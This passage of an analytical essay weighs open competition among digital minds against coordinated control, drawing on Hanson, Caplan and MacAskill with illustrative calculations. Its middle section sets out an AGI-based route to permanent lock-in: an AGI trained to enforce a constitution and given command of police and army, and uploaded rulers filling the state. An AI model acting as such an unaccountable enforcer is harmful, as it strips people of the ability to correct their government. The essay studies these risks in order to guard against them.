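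Other cases fit less well. India was divided for long periods without industrialising, and Europe stayed poor for most of the thousand years after Rome fell. China under the Song dynasty was one of the most inventive societies of its time, although a single government ruled most of the Chinese population. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gives more weight to Britain's coal and to land and resources in the Americas. Fragmentation also brought centuries of war, and European states took their rivalry overseas, harming the people they conquered.

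The economic historian Joel Mokyr has suggested that division could have helped because Europe had many rulers but one community of scholars, who wrote to each other across borders. A thinker whom one prince banned could publish under another and still reach readers everywhere. On this account, growth required contact as well as division. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, describe a general form of this tension, in which differences between people supply ideas to combine but also make it harder to communicate and work together.

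Mokyr's version is easier to reconcile with coordinated control than Hanson's. It requires independent places where people can try things and report the results, but the places that fail do not have to starve.

### Many experiments under a few rules

Such a world could have common rules against the worst kinds of competition and leave everything else open. Pope's *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree* defends a future of many societies under a few hard limits, such as bans on interstellar war and runaway colonisation. On Earth, communities might differ deeply in their schools, marriages and governments as long as none attacked another or stopped its members from leaving. A community with bad norms would then shrink because people left it rather than because they died.

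Selection could also work faster through imitation than through birth rates. If 100 communities adopted a new norm and 100 similar ones did not, differences in health, income or family size might show within a generation. People could then copy the communities that did better, without waiting for the others to die out.

Hanson agrees that the world needs more variety and would like it to subsidise ten or a hundred times as many new cults. He doubts people would allow this, because they enjoy foreign food, clothes and festivals but want to suppress groups that differ over death, democracy or the position of women. He also thinks differences last only in communities that isolate themselves. The Amish, for example, avoid cars partly because cars would bring them into contact with more outsiders.

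A right to leave means little to a child who has never learned how people live elsewhere, but teaching every child about the outside world would weaken the isolation that keeps communities different. The limits would also be the same for everyone, so no experiment within them could show whether the limits themselves were a mistake.

### Telling drift from improvement

Hanson's theory and its rivals make different predictions about how societies treat their failures. To test them, one could collect many reforms whose supporters stated their goals beforehand, and then measure the results. If societies dropped 30 percent of the failures within a generation and only 10 percent of the successes, they would be learning. If they dropped 20 percent of each, the changes would be drift, however sincerely people had argued for them. One could also test whether a norm spreads faster to other countries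 when its first adopters do well.

Some societies seem to have learned from a policy and reversed it. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, without having to be replaced by a society with different drinking habits. China took 36 years to give up the one-child limit, which is slow but still much faster than selection through birth rates. However, both were laws with visible effects, and Hanson worries more about habits that no legislature adopted and whose effects take several generations to appear.

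For those habits, one useful measure is the gap between what people want and what they get. Europeans typically say in surveys that about two children would be ideal, but they have fewer than one and a half on average. So low fertility is not simply an improvement that people chose, even if many of the changes behind it were. But a closing gap would not prove that a society had corrected itself, because what people want can change too. If people came to want only one child, the gap would disappear and the population would keep shrinking.

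## Who sets the criterion, and the risk of making it permanent

A government that controlled reproduction could satisfy people by creating ones who want what they already have. This makes control over replication harder to undo than most policies. Voters who dislike a tax can repeal it, but a rule about which minds may have successors, or which ideas schools pass on, helps determine who will later judge that rule.

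Suppose a society of digital minds votes 55 percent to 45 to adopt a licensing scheme for copying. The licensing board prefers cooperative minds and tends to see the scheme's supporters as more cooperative, so supporters get 10 percent more copies on average than opponents do. If copies keep their originals' opinions, the opposition shrinks to 24 percent after 10 generations and 7 percent after 25. With a new generation every week, that takes less than six months. Criticism is still allowed, but to gain a majority, critics now have to win over about 43 percent of the electorate instead of about 5 percent.

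### What ended earlier tyrannies

Past rulers who tried to make their power permanent failed, and the reasons for their failure might not apply to a world government. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan attributes the end of totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China to changes in leadership. Khrushchev turned against Stalin's legacy, Gorbachev's moderate reforms ran out of control, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. Caplan rejects the idea that the two systems had become unaffordable, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

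Caplan thinks these successors softened mainly because freer countries existed alongside their own. People abroad were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could shut out the world, but then it would stop learning and fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely, and its leaders would have no direct evidence that people could live better. Caplan suggests that a few totalitarian states dividing the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century, because life in each would look as miserable as in the others.

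In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance, or about half a percent per century, that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He based the figure on a judgement about history, not a calculation, and acknowledged that it involves guesswork. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours describes Caplan's figure as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism and considers the true risk much lower. But his estimate only requires the government to last a thousand years, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

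The estimate is based on very few historical cases, and one of them suggests that tyranny can be more durable than Caplan's explanation implies. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without liberalising, even though South Korea is far richer. Caplan expects free neighbours to overwhelm such a state in the long run, but they have not done so yet.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian world government better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin democratically, but he worries that it would have at least a modest chance of decaying into totalitarianism, with no free country left outside it.

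New technology could also solve the problem of succession. Leaders might live much longer, or use brain scans to keep secret doubters out of the party. Reliable lie detectors might help rivals to trust each other's promises, but a party could also use them to screen out doubters. Caplan imagines a state that breeds loyal citizens and raises them in its own orphanages. Judging by the arithmetic of eugenics, sterilising people with "disloyal" genes would take many generations to have much effect, but a state that designed digital minds could make the first generation loyal.

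### How values could be preserved

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about some feature of the future, so that far fewer outcomes have any real chance than before. A locked-in society may still change a great deal within that narrower range.

Their technical argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Imagine a world government that wants to keep its constitution for ever. It would take four steps:

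1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI command of the police and army, or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check whether the working copies have kept their goals as they learned.

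MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

Storing many copies makes accidental loss very unlikely if the copies fail independently. Suppose ten sites each have a 1 percent chance of losing their copy in any year, and the surviving sites replace whatever the others have lost. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰, and the total risk over a billion years is about 1 in 100 billion. But a war or a flaw in the sites' shared software could ruin every copy at once.

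Applying a constitution is harder than storing it. The original AGI would know nothing about practices invented after its training, and whoever explained them to it could slant its ruling. The first step is also a serious obstacle, because nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI a goal and be sure the AI will keep it.

Rulers might preserve themselves as well as their laws. MacAskill imagines Stalin as an upload whose copies fill the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a ruler could also design citizens who approved of the regime, and would then not need to watch them.

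Designed successors could make a society's values permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works in the same way, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's convictions might end it. Zealots could also alter themselves so that no future evidence would change a belief, and a movement could demand this of its members as proof of loyalty.

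None of this has to be ready when a government takes power. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 percent in the first period and halves each time the period doubles, the leaders have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If the periods still double but the risk stays at 10 percent, they have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and are certain to fall eventually.

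A milder version may already have happened. Assadi quotes the future president John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that the institutions taking shape in America would last for thousands of years, and warned that if they started out wrong, only an accident could put them right. MacAskill thinks the founders' values might persist for an extremely long time if the United States builds them into the first institutions that AGI enforces. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be.

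Others are less sure that anything could be so durable. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of that argument. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Riedel, whose informal notes he had linked to, later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which supplies much of the missing detail, though its argument is still about machines that nobody has built.

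### Whether competition can be shut off

Lock-in requires successors who share their makers' values, but a lineage that uses fewer resources to check this can multiply faster. In the invented example below, three lineages differ in how carefully they check.

| Lineage | Successors each | Share with the founder's values | Successors with the founder's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.8 | 100% | 1.80 |
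| Moderate | 2.0 | 95% | 1.90 |
| Careless | 2.1 | 80% | 1.68 |

The moderate lineage does best, even counting only the successors that keep its founder's values. After 50 generations, it has about 15 times as many of these as the strict lineage. But they make up only about 8 percent of its members. The rest have drifted in various directions, which gives selection new variation to act on. On this argument, competition favours beings that preserve their values fairly well but not perfectly, so it would never stop completely.

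How much checking is worthwhile would depend on the surroundings. Where there is unclaimed territory, or a new kind of mind that nobody fully understands, speed brings large rewards and checking is difficult. In a full and familiar world, those who check carefully would lose less. History weakly supports the argument, since the most powerful countries today are not the ones that enforce conformity most strictly.

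A singleton could forbid careless copying, but its own parts might still compete, with departments vying for funds and programs for computing time. The winners would not necessarily be those most loyal to the constitution. Suppressing this competition has dangers too. Assadi cites Hanson's observation that firms, legal systems and software all seem to rot with age, much as animals do, and a government without rivals might rot as well.

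These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could fix a society's values perfectly for a billion years. They offer less reassurance about the next thousand years, because a government that controlled every weapon could do enormous harm while it slowly decayed. The same drift could also weaken a good constitution.

### Agreeing on a criterion

Huxley's garden had one gardener with one taste, but people in a society have different tastes, and voting may not produce a single answer. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about which kind of mind to favour. The first prefers joyful minds, then learned ones, then loyal ones. The second prefers learned, then loyal, then joyful. The third prefers loyal, then joyful, then learned. Two thirds of voters then prefer joyful minds to learned ones, two thirds prefer learned to loyal, and two thirds prefer loyal to joyful. Whichever criterion wins,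 a majority would have preferred another, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

Learning and reflection might narrow such disagreements, but Assadi points out that if there are no moral facts for everyone to discover, people who start from different values could still disagree after careful reflection. So could people who start from the same values but reflect in different ways.

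A compromise that everyone can tolerate might also lose most of the available value if the best future is a very narrow target. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill argues in a series of essays that it probably is, and that humanity would have to aim at it deliberately and may well miss. But a narrow target also makes early certainty more dangerous, because a confident majority is more likely to have picked the wrong target than the right one. The eugenicists, for example, were confident and had the support of many leading scientists.

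### Measures and the people who apply them

Even a society that agreed on its values would have to select for something officials could measure. It might want happy minds but have to settle for minds that pass a test of happiness. A measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

Selection can produce this effect even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose 1 percent of digital minds have a quirk that makes them pass the happiness test every time, whatever they feel. The others are happy, but the test is crude, so each has only a 50 percent chance of passing. Only minds that pass may leave copies. The quirky minds double their numbers relative to the others in each round, and after ten rounds they make up 91 percent of the population. The pass rate has risen from about 50 percent to 96 percent, so officials can reasonably think the policy is a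 success.

Muir's hens did not cause this problem, because a hen cannot fake laying eggs or staying alive. A measure works best when it is hard to score well without having the quality people want. Survival and freedom from disease can be measured almost this directly, but happiness, wisdom and kindness cannot. Inspectors could keep changing the test, but they would need some other way to tell which minds were really happy.

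Rulers may also replace the agreed criterion with one that suits them. A licensing board that promotes "responsible" minds can gradually come to treat obedience as responsibility. MacAskill adds that people who seize power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator could reflect and improve, but would never have to listen to an opposing argument.

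Caplan concludes that individuals, not governments, should control genetic technology. He argues that parents want many different things for their children, so their choices would preserve variety, while a government might want docility. A reader of his 2015 post on Econlib objected that insurers could press parents to remove expensive traits, and that social pressure could remove unfashionable ones. This weakens Caplan's contrast between parents and governments, but parents can still resist a fashion more easily than a law.

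The wish to prevent a bad future can attract the wrong rulers. Caplan observes that totalitarian movements typically claim that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. A campaign to save consciousness from competition would fit that description even if its founders were sincere.

Such a campaign would also have to act early. In Greek myth, Cronus heard that one of his children would overthrow him, so he swallowed them as they were born. A society that fears locust-like values has a similar motive to destroy new kinds of mind before they are strong enough to resist. It would have to rely on predictions, because those minds would not yet have harmed anyone. Suppose 1 in 1,000 new types is dangerous, and a test identifies 99 percent of the dangerous types but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 new types, the test would flag 99 dangerous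 ones and 999 harmless ones. The society would destroy about ten harmless types for each dangerous one, and some of those harmless types might have turned out better than their makers.

Slowing a suspect's growth would be less drastic than destroying it. The society could limit a new type to a few thousand copies, watch how they behave, and raise the limit if they do no harm. But a clever and patient type could behave well until the limit rose, so this method causes fewer wrongful deaths but misses some dangerous minds.

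### How competition could become permanent

Refusing to control anything would not keep the future open, because competition could also make one outcome permanent. In one of the two ways Assadi describes, technology stops improving, and a set of practices that beats every alternative could then stay dominant indefinitely. Farming societies dominated for thousands of years until the industrial revolution transformed them, but after the last such revolution, no new invention would displace the dominant practices.

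Competition could also change what people value before they can choose. If digital minds evolved to love only work and then formed a wise and democratic world government, that government would probably use its freedom to organise more work.

The results of competition could become permanent even sooner if settled stars are easy to defend, because their first owners could keep them as long as they liked. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. A rule of first come, first served would give the stars to whoever was strongest when launches became possible, and an auction would give them to whoever was richest. The owners might later trade or give some away, but a lead that would once have lasted a few decades could shape the whole future, without any ruler having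 imposed that outcome or being able to reverse it.

### Comparing the two paths

Both paths can therefore end in something permanent, and the choice between them depends on how good and how likely each outcome is. The numbers below are only illustrative. A future in which control goes well scores 1, an empty universe scores 0, and futures worse than that score below 0. Unchecked competition scores 0.4, averaged over everything it might produce.

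| Result of control | Value | Hopeful odds | Cautious odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes well | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| It stagnates | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| It becomes a tyranny | −0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| **Expected value** | | **0.49** | **0.34** |

Control is better than competition under the hopeful odds but worse under the cautious odds. Moving 10 percentage points from success to tyranny reverses the ranking. If the chance of stagnation stays at 30 percent, the two paths are equally good when the chance of tyranny is 26 percent.

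Caplan's 5 percent estimate does not show which odds are more realistic, because it covers all futures, including those in which no world government forms. If there were a one in four chance of a world government, and lasting totalitarianism could arise only under one, his estimate would imply that such a government had a 20 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. That matches the hopeful odds, but the one in four is invented, and a lower chance of world government would imply a higher chance of lasting tyranny under one.

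The result depends as much on the values as on the odds. A tyranny that tortured vast numbers of digital minds could be much worse than −0.5. At −2, control would score only 0.19 even with the hopeful odds. Competition is also hard to value. Someone who expects it to eliminate consciousness might give it 0.1, making control better in both columns, while someone who shares Millidge's view that competition produces kindness and curiosity might give it 0.7, making control worse in both. Tomasik's point about learning through pain applies to both paths, since either could contain a great deal of suffering.

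Attempts at control may also fail, and a failed attempt that started a war would be worse than no attempt. Assadi measures the problem's tractability as the difference between the risk if nobody acts and the risk after the best achievable effort. He suspects this difference is small, because the people most worried about competition tend to believe that leaders have little power over history. If half of all attempts failed and left competition as it was, the advantage of control under the hopeful odds would fall from 0.09 to 0.045.

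Control need not be a single decision, although the comparison treats it as one. Most of the danger comes from tyranny, the bottom row of the table, so a design that made tyranny less likely or easier to end could be worth more than one that chose a slightly better criterion.

### Keeping control reversible

Work on such designs is at an early stage. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes its proposals for improving the long-term future as only potential actions.

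A society could ban a few clearly dangerous types, such as minds with locust-like values, and leave everything else alone. It would not have to agree on the best kind of life, and it would make fewer mistakes than a society that licensed every birth. But even a short list of bans can require a very powerful enforcer. To find a forbidden mind, inspectors might need access to every computer able to run one, and they could then use that access to enforce any other rule. MacAskill warns that even a commitment to minimal moral norms could lead step by step to thorough lock-in. The number of banned types is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Inspectors would have less to abuse if their software reported only whether a banned mind was present, like the program for checking warheads.

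Expiry dates force a government to defend its rules again. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. But some temporary measures become permanent by habit. Britain brought back income tax for three years in 1842. The tax is still due to expire every April, and Parliament always renews it.

Rules about reproduction need expiry dates set in generations instead of years. In the licensing example, a five-year limit would cover about 260 weekly generations, and by then hardly any opponents would be left to vote. If renewal required a two-thirds majority, opponents could block it only if the vote came within the first five generations.

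Protecting dissent means protecting dissenters' ability to leave successors as well as their freedom to speak. Even a licensing board that ignored applicants' opinions might favour traits that correlate with particular opinions. One remedy would use the same technology that makes lock-in possible. Before a rule took effect, a society of digital minds could store copies of a random sample of its members, including critics. Every few generations it would wake the copies, show them the results, and let them repeal the rule. This would extend Bostrom's safety pact from one upload to a whole society.

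The stored jury would have weaknesses of its own. Whoever ran the archive could tamper with the copies or mislead them about the world outside. Even without such interference, the jury could hold back moral progress, as people from 1800 might if they could veto modern laws. It would be safer to let the jury send a rule back to living voters, with its reasons, than to let it decide alone.

Some rules may have to be permanent so that others can change. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This is a form of lock-in, but it preserves people's ability to correct later mistakes. An AGI that enforced only such a rule would be less dangerous than one that enforced a complete moral code, as long as nobody could persuade it to interpret the rule more broadly.

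Regions with different rules would restore the outside comparison that Caplan considers so important. Suppose any government has a 30 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. With a single world government, there is a 30 percent chance that everyone ends up under tyranny. With five independent regions, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one becomes a tyranny, but only about a 0.2 percent chance that all five do. The expected share of people living under tyranny is 30 percent in both cases. The calculation fails if the regions copy each other's mistakes or one conquers the rest. If one region allowed unlimited copying, its population could soon outgrow all the others, so the regions would still need a common limit on growth and a way to enforce it.

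Societies could also postpone the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as claiming other stars, creating minds whose values nobody can alter, and giving one AGI command of every weapon. Suppose a century of study would raise the odds of successful control from the figure in the cautious column to the one in the hopeful column. Waiting would be better than choosing either path now, as long as the delay lost less than about 18 percent of the future's value.

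The physical loss from waiting a century would probably be tiny, since stars last for billions of years. The political risk is larger. Competition would continue during the delay and could change who did the studying, and leaders could use the time to entrench themselves. Someone would also have to enforce the delay, and a body able to do that everywhere would already have many of the powers of a world government.
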